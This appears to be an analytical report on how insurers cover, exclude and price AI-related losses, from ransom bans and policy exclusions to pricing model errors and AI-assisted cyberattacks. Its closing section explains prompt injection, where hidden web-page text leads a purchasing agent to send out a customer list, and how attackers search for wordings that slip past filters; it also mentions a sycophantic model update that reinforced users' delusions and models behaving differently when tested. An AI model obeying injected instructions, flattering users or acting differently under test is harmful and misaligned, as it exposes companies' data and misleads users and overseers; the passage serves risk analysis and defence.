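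Governments have mostly confined bans on ransom payments to public bodies. North Carolina and Florida passed laws in 2021 and 2022 that forbid state agencies and local governments to pay, and the British government has proposed a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The American laws have not stopped attacks. In 2024 the RansomHub gang stole data from Florida's Department of Health and published it when the department did not pay. A single case cannot show whether the law reduced attacks overall. If criminals mostly break in wherever they can, without checking who is insured, they may also not check who is legally allowed to pay.

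Sanctions already act as a partial ban on ransom payments, because American and British law forbids paying certain gangs and insurers cannot reimburse victims who do. Gangs have responded by changing their names. A reinsurance executive told MacColl and colleagues that when nobody can identify the attacker, people tend to assume it is not under sanctions, and the claim goes ahead.

A narrower proposal would let victims pay ransoms but forbid insurers to reimburse them. In the example, this could bring the insured company back to the same $30,000 as the uninsured company, which is less than an attack costs. Meurs and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that the ban might achieve nothing if the insurer's payments for other losses left the company with enough money to pay the ransom itself. Denying all cover to victims who pay would prevent this but could bankrupt companies that cannot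 recover without the criminals' decryption key.

Neither research team favours an outright ban. MacColl and colleagues want insurers to agree on the steps a victim must take before paying, including reporting the attack to the authorities. The 2025 team, whose lead author works for the Dutch police, prefers a tax on ransoms or a legal cap. With a cap of $75,000 and an unchanged 50 per cent chance of payment, an attack on the insured company would be worth $37,500 to the attacker, just under its cost. The cap could backfire if the lower price persuaded more victims to pay. If the chance of payment rose to 60 per cent, the attack would be worth $45,000.

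Insurers could get some of the same effect through their own contracts. Meurs and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit for ransoms than for lost income, or making the client pay part of any ransom. In the outage example, if the policy still covered 90 per cent of lost income but only half of a ransom, refusing to pay would cost the company $30,000, so it would agree to a ransom of no more than $60,000, with the insurer paying half.

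## Which AI losses do insurers now cover or exclude?

Ordinary business policies still cover many AI losses because they do not mention AI. American insurers have won approval to exclude generative AI from many of those policies, much as they once excluded cyber losses, but there is little evidence of how often they use these exclusions. A small specialist market sells explicit AI cover, mostly with maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million.

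### Silent coverage

Suppose a furniture company uses a language model to write assembly instructions. The model leaves out a bolt, and a bookcase falls on a customer. The company's commercial general liability (CGL) policy covers injuries that its products cause, whoever or whatever wrote the instructions, so the insurer would normally pay. Coverage lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*

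The policy that pays usually depends on the legal claim, not the technology. According to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a claim that a hiring tool discriminated would probably fall under employment practices cover, while a claim over faulty software would fall under technology errors-and-omissions cover. One AI failure can lead to both kinds of claim, and if each insurer narrows its policy separately, some of the loss may be left uncovered.

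Insurers have mostly not charged for silent AI cover, where a policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI risks. In February 2026 the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that commercial general liability (CGL) insurers do not model or price these risks. CSIS also cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The estimate is from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells explicit cover. In a survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of companies with over 50 employees believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI.

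### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers. Three optional ISO endorsements on generative AI became available in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion. The table draws on Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

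| Form | Type of policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
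| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims arising from the use or development of AI of any kind |

CG 40 47 would remove the furniture company's cover for the falling bookcase, but CG 40 48 would not. Either form would remove cover for an AI-written advertisement that defamed a competitor. Neither would have made much difference to Air Canada, because its customer's loss was purely financial and general liability policies do not usually cover such losses. A company in that position would claim on errors-and-omissions cover, which Berkley's form restricts.

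The ISO forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. AI does not have to be the main cause of a loss for the exclusion to apply. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate or design decision. If that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job.

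Berkley's exclusion is broader. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation might be enough to trigger the exclusion. It also covers claims over a client's failure to spot AI content from someone else, and over the client's own AI policies and procedures. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### Are insurers using the exclusions?

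More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to CSIS. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among them. Regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

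A separate analysis by the data company Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41 per cent of filings from January to April 2026 and rejected less than 1 per cent, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from the insurance agents' association Big "I". The two approval rates may be compatible. If the remaining filings were still pending, regulators had approved more than 97 per cent of those they had decided. Their reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording and a missing or inadequate definition of generative AI.

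Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can create dozens of these records by filing several forms in every state. If the records came from about 60 insurers, each would account for an average of nearly 70. "In force" means that the insurer may attach the form, so a single record could apply to no policies or to thousands. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, nevertheless treats the 2,369 records as evidence of widespread use.

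Insurers often file forms that they have no immediate plan to use. Big "I" calls such a form a "back-pocket tool", which underwriters may apply only to their riskiest clients. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them.

Commercial pressure could limit the adoption of AI exclusions, because an insurer that excludes a technology its clients use every day may lose them to a competitor. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). However, a count of AI endorsements would miss some of the narrowing in coverage. Fenwick reports that insurers can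 also remove AI losses by revising definitions elsewhere in a policy that still looks neutral about AI.

### What specialist policies cover

Explicit AI cover, also called affirmative coverage, comes as a standalone policy or as an addition to an older one. The main products differ in what has to go wrong before they pay:

| Seller | What it covers | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Model accuracy that falls below an agreed level | – |
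| Armilla | Poor AI performance, invented answers and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, for clients that undergo its audit | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | – |
| Coalition | The cost of responding to a deepfake | – |
| AXA XL | Corrupted training data, unauthorised use of data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act | – |

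PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Larger insurers are also adding AI cover to existing products. The specialist insurer CFC did so for seven types of policy in June 2026.

These policies have important gaps. AXA XL's endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but excludes those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can inspect a client's own model much more easily than one the client uses through a service, but most businesses rely on services. Coalition's endorsement would have helped Arup with the costs of responding to its deepfake fraud, but coverage for the stolen money would have depended on the wording of a crime policy.

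### Mapping the market

Leung and colleagues tried to measure how far the market covers AI. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items, made up of 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy and six exclusions or groups of exclusions. Of the 1,430 combinations, 969 were irrelevant or had no clear public position. The other 461 broke down as follows:

- **Affirmative:** 243 (52.7 per cent)
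- **Silent:** 127 (27.5 per cent)
- **Excluded:** 91 (19.7 per cent)

The percentages are based on marketing material and public filings, not paid claims. The researchers counted a threat such as "hallucination" (invented answers) as affirmatively covered if a product page named it, even though conditions in the contract might prevent a payout. They regard the affirmative share as an upper bound.

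The result also depends on what the researchers chose to count. A start-up's product counts as much as an ISO exclusion that insurers across the country can adopt. Berkley's form accounts for 39 excluded threats, but the ISO forms account for only three because the researchers included only those that the published wording directly captures. If the ISO forms also excluded 39 threats, and the extra combinations previously had no position, the affirmative share would fall to 49 per cent and the excluded share would rise to 26 per cent.

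Insurers claim that eight products cover invented answers and nine cover infringement of intellectual property. They do not claim that any product covers employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, or "AI-washing", in which a company misleads investors about its AI. No product covers the combined losses of many insurers' clients when a shared foundation model fails.

A table that Jia and colleagues adapted from the broker Aon looks much bleaker. It compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and rates 10 of the 112 combinations as available, 19 as limited and 83 as excluded unless the client buys a customised addition. CSIS counts 13, 9 and 90, and presents the table as showing that insurers are retreating. But many of the exclusions have nothing to do with AI. Employment policies, for instance, do not usually cover patent infringement of any kind.

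### What businesses want

Jia and colleagues surveyed businesses in February 2025 and found that more than 90 per cent wanted insurance for generative AI risks. Over two-thirds would pay at least 10 per cent more in premiums for it, but among companies with fewer than 50 employees, less than 40 per cent would pay that much more. Cybersecurity was the risk respondents most often wanted covered, chosen by over half.

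The survey included only companies that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so it probably overstates demand among businesses generally. Companies that express interest may also not buy, as cyber insurers have found with smaller companies. The survey report cites a Deloitte forecast that the AI insurance market will reach $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032, less than a third of what cyber insurers collect now.

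The report's grading of generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability has become a common argument that AI is hard to insure, but CSIS summarises it inconsistently. One CSIS passage lists the same three failures as the report, with difficulties on five other criteria and a pass on one. Another lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, and describes all six remaining criteria as at risk. The report treats frequency as a lesser problem because it expects AI losses to become common enough to pool in the medium term.

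### Cover for frontier developers

Frontier developers face lawsuits for far more than the limits that specialist AI insurers offer. OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is six times AIUC's highest limit, but a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic is paying from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which reportedly arranged OpenAI's cover, has acknowledged that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model developers.

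Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives. A captive lets a company set money aside for future claims and gives it access to reinsurance. But the parent company still bears the whole loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

Developers also limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a model error, it can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect customers against some intellectual property claims. For most other losses, the company using the model has to rely on its own insurance or pay itself.

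### Are insurers withdrawing?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability silently, and they expect explicit cover to grow from a tiny base, as cyber insurance did. They also recommend considering each kind of liability separately, since difficulty insuring one need not affect the others.

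CSIS argues that insurers are already regulating AI "by withdrawal", because many businesses will avoid activities they cannot insure and specialist policies are too small to fill the gap. This argument depends on insurers attaching the new exclusions widely, and the filing figures do not show that they do. CSIS accepts that most current policies still cover AI.

The exclusions are a more serious problem for Abraham and Sharkey's point about silent coverage, because they remove that coverage. Lam defends them on the grounds that an underwriter who cannot exclude AI might refuse to insure the client at all. But a client that loses silent coverage needs somewhere else to buy coverage. When ISO dealt with cyber losses in general liability policies, companies could already buy standalone cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that no admitted product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state-regulated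 forms) yet replaces what the AI exclusions remove.

Even a company that can afford a specialist policy may not get back the cover that an exclusion removes. If CG 40 47 removed the furniture company's cover for the injured customer's claim, a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level would not necessarily cover that claim.

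## Can accidental AI losses be priced?

Insurers can price some accidental AI losses, and Munich Re has done so since 2018. Pricing works best for a model that repeats one narrow task thousands of times and makes errors that cost little and are easy to count. Pricing is harder for AI agents with open-ended jobs, and hardest for a fault in a foundation model that many clients share.

### Performance guarantees

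Munich Re's first AI policy covered an anti-fraud model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Munich Re's aiSure cover often backs an AI company's guarantee to its customers that a model will reach a certain accuracy. If the model falls short, the insurer pays the compensation. Another version covers businesses for losses from models they use themselves.

Both sides need a threshold they can check. The insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million of this cover with Munich Re. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, gave three examples of such thresholds in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* (2026). A property model might be guaranteed to give valuations within 10 per cent of the sale price, a quality-control system to catch 95 per cent of defects, and a fraud detector to catch 98 per cent of frauds. Carrier Management describes a guarantee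 on a model that estimates the health of electric-car batteries.

The insurer judges whether a promise is realistic by comparing the model's past predictions with what happened. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, adds stress tests and checks on how accuracy varies over time and between groups of cases. For models that predict a number, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate the chance that the true value lies within a chosen distance of the prediction. An insurer could use it to estimate how often a house will sell within 10 per cent of its valuation.

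Suppose a bank faces 50,000 fraudulent transactions a year, averaging $200 each. In past data, its fraud detector missed 1.5 per cent, equivalent to 750 a year. The detector's maker guarantees that it will catch 98 per cent, which allows 1,000 misses. The following year it misses 3 per cent, so the bank loses $300,000 to 1,500 frauds. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors above expectation, while Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes the payout as the losses incurred. The bank receives $100,000 if the contract pays only for misses beyond the guarantee, but the full $300,000 if it pays for every miss once the detector has broken the guarantee.

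Bad luck alone would almost never trigger this policy. If misses are independent, their standard deviation is about 27 a year, and the threshold is 250 misses above the average. The client makes so many predictions that the law of large numbers applies within a single policy. A payout would therefore nearly always mean that the model, the fraudsters or the bank's customers had changed, and the premium mainly covers that risk.

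Claims should be simple to settle, since the client already records the model's accuracy. Reinsurance News reports that insurers can pay without long investigations. Bertram said the cover had a claims history but gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how profitable it has been.

The model's errors are not always so easy to isolate. US mortgage lenders are exploring cover for "excess" defaults caused by mistakes in AI credit screening, according to a Financial Times report summarised on the page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*. A recession would also raise defaults, at many lenders at once. The cover is not meant to protect against that, so the contract needs a way to separate the recession's effect from the model's.

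Generative AI poses a more basic problem, because a question may have many acceptable answers. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Computer Weekly that the company treats an invented answer as an error like those it has insured since 2018. To count such errors, it wants a precise definition of a false answer, a single specified task, and limits on what users can ask. A chatbot for one airline's refund questions could meet these conditions much more easily than a general assistant.

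### Tests in place of a loss history

Trout and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI agents, using test results as "quasi-actuarial data" until insurers have enough claims. Trout's employer, AIUC, sells insurance together with audits against its own AIUC-1 standard, as Fortune (2025) reported, so it would benefit if insurers accepted tests as a basis for pricing. The proposed formula is:

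Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, which insurers can estimate from past incidents and from similar mistakes by human employees. Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, helps them estimate the worst case. They estimate probability from tests under normal conditions. Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of actions an agent takes. The next two factors adjust for the system's safeguards and the client's industry, and the accumulation loading is an extra charge for losses that could hit many clients at once.

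Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1−*p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 per cent. The insurer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher. But if the client's agent takes 10 million actions a year, a rate of 0.03 per cent means 3,000 failures, which would cost $1.5 million at $500 each.

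The true rate could also be far lower. An insurer that initially considered every failure rate equally likely would now expect a rate of about 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 failures costing $500,000 in total. Suppose good safeguards reduce the price by 20 per cent, a risky industry raises it by 50 per cent, and the accumulation loading adds 25 per cent. With a 10 per cent profit margin, the premium is about $833,000. Using the 0.03 per cent rate would triple it to $2.5 million. In this example, uncertainty about the failure rate matters more than any of the adjustments, but the formula has no separate charge for it.

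More testing narrows the range, but ruling out even rare failures takes a very large number of tests. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI system fails no more than once in 10 million actions, the insurer would need to see it complete about 30 million actions without a failure. That may be feasible for short, automated tasks, but it is much less feasible for an agent that works for hours and can cause a serious loss only in unusual circumstances. Red teaming can find some of those circumstances, but if it finds none, they may still exist.

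The payout also depends on how the policy counts failures. Suppose it has a $10,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit for each loss. If 3,000 failures of $500 are separate losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one loss because the same defect caused them all, the insurer pays $250,000. Munich Re's *aiSure* points out that an AI system keeps making the same mistake until somebody finds and corrects it, so this question will come up often. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state, for example, whether similar false answers from one bad dataset are a single loss.

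Tests have an advantage over industry-wide claims data because they measure the client's own system. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues cite, researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from frontier models of comparable capability and got very different results. An insurer that charged the same premium for all of them would risk attracting the clients with the riskiest models. Insurers have also priced risks without much loss data before. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which later proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because AI models, unlike reactors, are redesigned every few months.

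### When use no longer resembles the tests

The calculation assumes that the agent's real work resembles its tests. Suppose 1 per cent of customers' requests are of a type the tests left out, and the agent fails on 5 per cent of those. That produces 5,000 failures in 10 million actions, above the supposed maximum of 3,000, even though every test result was accurate. The estimate would also be unreliable if the model behaved differently when tested.

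Prosiegel distinguishes two ways a sound estimate can become outdated. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a fraud detector trained on card payments is used on bank transfers. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. A sequence of small payments that used to be harmless may become a sign of fraud after criminals adopt a new method.

The model can also change during the policy year. A company that uses a foundation model through a service may not know when the provider has updated it. In such cases Munich Re may pause the cover or change the accuracy threshold or fee. These measures protect the insurer but return part of the risk to the client. Cover that stops as soon as the insurer expects a model to deteriorate is worth much less than cover that lasts the full year.

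Greater use has a more predictable effect on losses. If the client's agent takes 40 million actions instead of 10 million and its failure rate stays the same, expected losses quadruple. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track use directly, much as some car insurers track driving, and to repeat technical tests every few months. They report that use often jumps when a company moves from a trial to full operation, so a premium based on the trial would soon be too low.

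### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

AIUC estimated that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent from 2023 to 2025. Its index of incidents rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level, while its index of use rose to 19 times its 2023 level.

The incident index averages four series: reports in the AI Incident Database, disclosures by OpenAI, disclosures by Anthropic, and lawsuits over generative AI. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of data that models process, and business spending on access to models. AIUC gave business spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumer use.

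The decline does not depend on any one of these series. When AIUC removed each in turn, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11 to 31 per cent of its 2023 level. But the indices cover only three years, with some data missing for 2023, and they do not isolate accidents. Anthropic may ban an account for attempted misuse that caused no loss, and a lawsuit is only an allegation.

Some of the biases could also produce an apparent decline by themselves. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine. Newer models also process more data for the same task, which inflates the measure of use. In the one comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by only about 12 per cent from 2024 to 2025, though better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

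Even if the estimate is right, the total number of incidents nearly quadrupled. An insurer that charged each client a flat premium would have needed to raise it substantially. One that charged by use could have cut its rates if the average loss per incident had not risen, but a fivefold rise in that loss would cancel out the fall in incidents per use.

Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing. They contrast the small Air Canada claim with a 2025 lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleged that false claims by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also expect some wrongful-death suits against AI companies to settle for millions. These are selected cases, and several are unresolved. Even if the distribution of losses per use stayed the same, the largest loss would tend to grow because people use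 AI far more. But companies are also giving AI more consequential work, and Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which capability improved faster than reliability. A test that counts errors without measuring their cost would miss any resulting rise in the cost per error.

### One model, many clients

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80 per cent of the business market for AI models, according to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. An update to one provider's model can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of companies' products at once.

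OpenAI made such a change in 2025, when it updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable. It withdrew the update about a week later because many people found the model sycophantic, such as when it reinforced users' delusions. As in the CrowdStrike outage, one company's update reached a huge number of users, but this time the computers kept working. Companies notice a crash at once, but plausible wrong answers can continue for weeks before anyone complains.

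Suppose each of the three providers serves 270 clients in the original pool of 1,000 chatbots and has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing an update that costs each of those clients $100,000. One such update would cost the insurer $24.3 million after deductibles, almost ten times its annual premium income. The risk of these updates would add about $730 per policy in expected claims and, with capital at 8 per cent a year, about $1,900 in capital costs. The premium would roughly double, from $2,500 to about $5,100. The earlier variance formula implies that adding clients who use the same three providers would not remove this risk.

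The 1 per cent figure is invented, and insurers have little to replace it with. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that no historical losses exist for estimating how strongly AI failures cluster, and suggests using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and earlier faulty model releases instead.

Some experimental evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained various models on the same data and compared their errors. Every pair of models that predicted house prices had positively correlated errors. Correlations were more widespread among language models adapted to classify financial news than among image models, even though the language models came from several developers. This suggests that an insurer may gain less than it hopes from spreading clients across providers.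 However, the models compared all answered the same questions. Companies use AI for different jobs, so their financial losses may be much less correlated than the models' errors.

Trout and colleagues argue that a provider's failure might not reach every client, because providers run several families of models and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Backups help mainly with outages, since a company that gets wrong answers has no reason to switch until it notices them. A backup may also have the same fault if its seller relies on the same foundation model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers' own AI tools, but adds that a provider's correction can also help every user at once.

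### Excluding the upstream model

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers control this risk for now by excluding losses that originate in the foundation model, including outages, systemic defects and invented answers. Insurers would still cover mistakes in how the client sets up and uses the model. In the chatbot example, an exclusion that worked perfectly would bring the premium back to $2,500 or less.

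But a broad exclusion could remove much of what the client wanted to insure. If a chatbot makes up a refund policy, the error may well come from the foundation model. The client might then recover little from the provider, because standard contracts cap the provider's liability.

It can also be hard to prove where an error came from. Suppose a bank's AI agent gives a customer the wrong tax rate. The model may have invented the figure, the bank may have supplied an outdated document, or the bank's instructions may have told the agent to always give a definite answer. An investigator could put the same question to the foundation model without the bank's software, then check the documents and instructions. Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable unless the client has kept detailed logs.

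Logs may not be enough to establish the cause either. Investigators may be unable to reproduce the error, because a model can answer the same question differently the second time and the provider may have withdrawn the version involved. The causes can also combine, as when the model invents a figure only because the bank's instructions discourage it from admitting uncertainty. As with war exclusions, the insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applies. Trout and colleagues accept that few claims will be large enough to justify a full investigation.

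A lower payout limit for widespread events, which some cyber policies have, could be more practical. If the chatbot insurer paid each client at most $25,000 when a provider's update caused widespread losses, the bad event would cost it $6.75 million instead of $24.3 million. Clients would keep full cover for isolated wrong answers, wherever they originated. The insurer would still have to show that the claims had a common cause, but it could look for a pattern across many clients instead of tracing each error through one company's software.

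### The six criteria

Leung and colleagues judge that invented answers and declining accuracy meet all six of their insurability criteria, but that the failure of a shared foundation model violates three of them: independence, bounded maximum loss and affordability. The distinction is useful, but a faulty update to a shared model can cause invented answers at thousands of companies, so the same kind of error can belong to either category.

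1. **Chance occurrence: met.** An unexpected error is a matter of chance for the client.
2. **Assessable probability and severity: met for narrow tasks, partly met for agents.** Insurers can measure frequent, cheap errors well. Tests reveal much less about rare, expensive ones, and the results can become outdated within the policy year.
3. **Independence: met for faults in a client's own system, but not for faults in a shared model.** An insurer can pool the first kind in the ordinary way.
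4. **Bounded maximum loss: met for each client, but not automatically for the insurer.** Besides the limit on each policy, the insurer needs a limit or exclusion for events that affect many clients.
5. **Affordable premium: met for some performance guarantees, uncertain for agents.** Companies already buy the guarantees. For agents, the price depends heavily on the unknown chance of a shared failure, and on how much of that failure the policy covers.
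6. **Absence of intent or moral hazard: largely met.** Nobody intends these losses, but a company with an insured guarantee has less reason to pay for retraining when its model starts to deteriorate, unless the insurer monitors accuracy.

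## Can losses from AI misuse be insured?

When criminals use AI against a client, insurers often already pay, mostly under ordinary cyber and crime policies. Losses are harder to insure when an outsider manipulates the client's own AI agent, or when victims sue an AI developer because a customer used its model to hurt them.

### Criminals who use AI against a client

In 2026 an employee joined a video call with what looked like the chief executive of the parent company, who described a confidential acquisition in Asia. The employee then dealt with a fake law firm and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong. Daniel Woods describes this in Insurance Journal as a real claim at the cyber insurer Coalition. As in the Arup fraud, the loss was accidental from the victim's point of view, and it was small enough to fall within an ordinary policy limit.

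QBE's head of cyber, Serene Davis, calls AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If AI leads to a conventional cyber incident, QBE's cyber policies still cover the loss.

Coverage under crime policies is less clear because, according to Leung and colleagues, it is unsettled whether AI-generated content counts as a "direct" communication. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents, in which deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat. Only three insurance products explicitly claim to cover deepfake fraud, while seven cover declining model accuracy, for which the study found no incidents. This mismatch may be less serious than it looks, because older crime policies can cover deepfake fraud without mentioning it, and gradual declines in accuracy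 rarely make the news.

### The surge of autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen an increase in attackers exploiting software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools exploit familiar weaknesses, but work faster and more cheaply than people do. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups are using one of these tools. The NCSC thinks standard security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

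Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms for Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, many of 30 to 100 per cent. Mihoko Matsubara, chief cybersecurity strategist at the telecommunications company NTT, said that attacks in Japan "have been skyrocketing". But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase from the previous year, and Rapid7 handled 41 per cent more incidents but saw no rise in severe ones.

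Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Claims Journal. These are incidents rather than insurance claims, and some will have cost less than the client's retention, the part of a loss the client bears itself. At the insurer Coalition, the overall frequency of claims was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, but claims for compromised email accounts became 30 per cent more frequent in late 2025 and kept rising in 2026. Woods sees growing evidence that automation contributed to this rise. Criminals used to write the messages and search the inboxes by hand.

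If the number of claims rose by 30 to 100 per cent for a whole year and the average claim stayed the same, the 2025 US loss ratio would rise from 53 per cent to between 69 and 106 per cent. The upper figure matches the worst ratio among the large insurers in 2020. But if Rapid7's experience is typical, the extra incidents are mostly minor and the loss ratio would rise much less.

A surge in attacks can also make each claim more expensive. On 29 October the response company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. If a client losing $100,000 a day has to wait four extra days for specialists, its claim grows by $400,000, even though the attack was no worse. Property insurers face the same problem after a hurricane, when builders are scarce. The costs of attacks by unrelated criminals can therefore rise together.

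Cyber insurance prices had not risen in response by early December. In September, the rating agency Moody's said they were falling as AI attacks accelerated (Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*). They were still falling in October, according to Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, and had only levelled off in the United States by December. An opinion article in Insurance Journal had predicted in May that premiums would rise and that some cyber risks might become difficult to insure. That prediction may have been early, since cyber policies usually last a year and an October surge would mostly affect prices in 2027. In November, Coalition warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*).

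Policy terms have changed little so far. Insurers are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, although some are discussing excluding losses that a single AI model or platform causes at many companies.

The "amplifier" view is sound for separate frauds and break-ins, but AI can also make losses more correlated. On 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The May article argues that insurers depend on the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first losses, when clients can install a fix. AI helps attackers shorten that time, though it also speeds up repairs. Horne said that major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

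### An outsider who manipulates the client's agent

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page that contains instructions hidden from human readers. The agent follows them and sends the company's customer list to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In 2025, researchers reported a prompt injection weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that did not require the victim to click on anything.

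A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker. Ordinary tests estimate how often the agent fails on the inputs that customers are likely to send, but an attacker looks for the input most likely to make it fail. Suppose one wording in 10,000 fools the agent, which gives it an average failure rate of 0.01 per cent, the same as in the earlier pricing example. If an attacker can test wordings on the same model for a cent each, finding one that works costs $100 on average, and the attacker can then use it repeatedly.

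Filters that look for malicious instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Leung and colleagues put the filters' accuracy at about 95 per cent on known patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 50. Attacks that use new patterns could get through more often.

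Leung and colleagues therefore want companies to redesign such agents before relying on insurance. They use a rule from the software developer Simon Willison, that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta". If the purchasing agent needed an employee's approval to send anything outside the company, the hidden text might still fool it, but the customer list would stay inside unless the employee approved the message.

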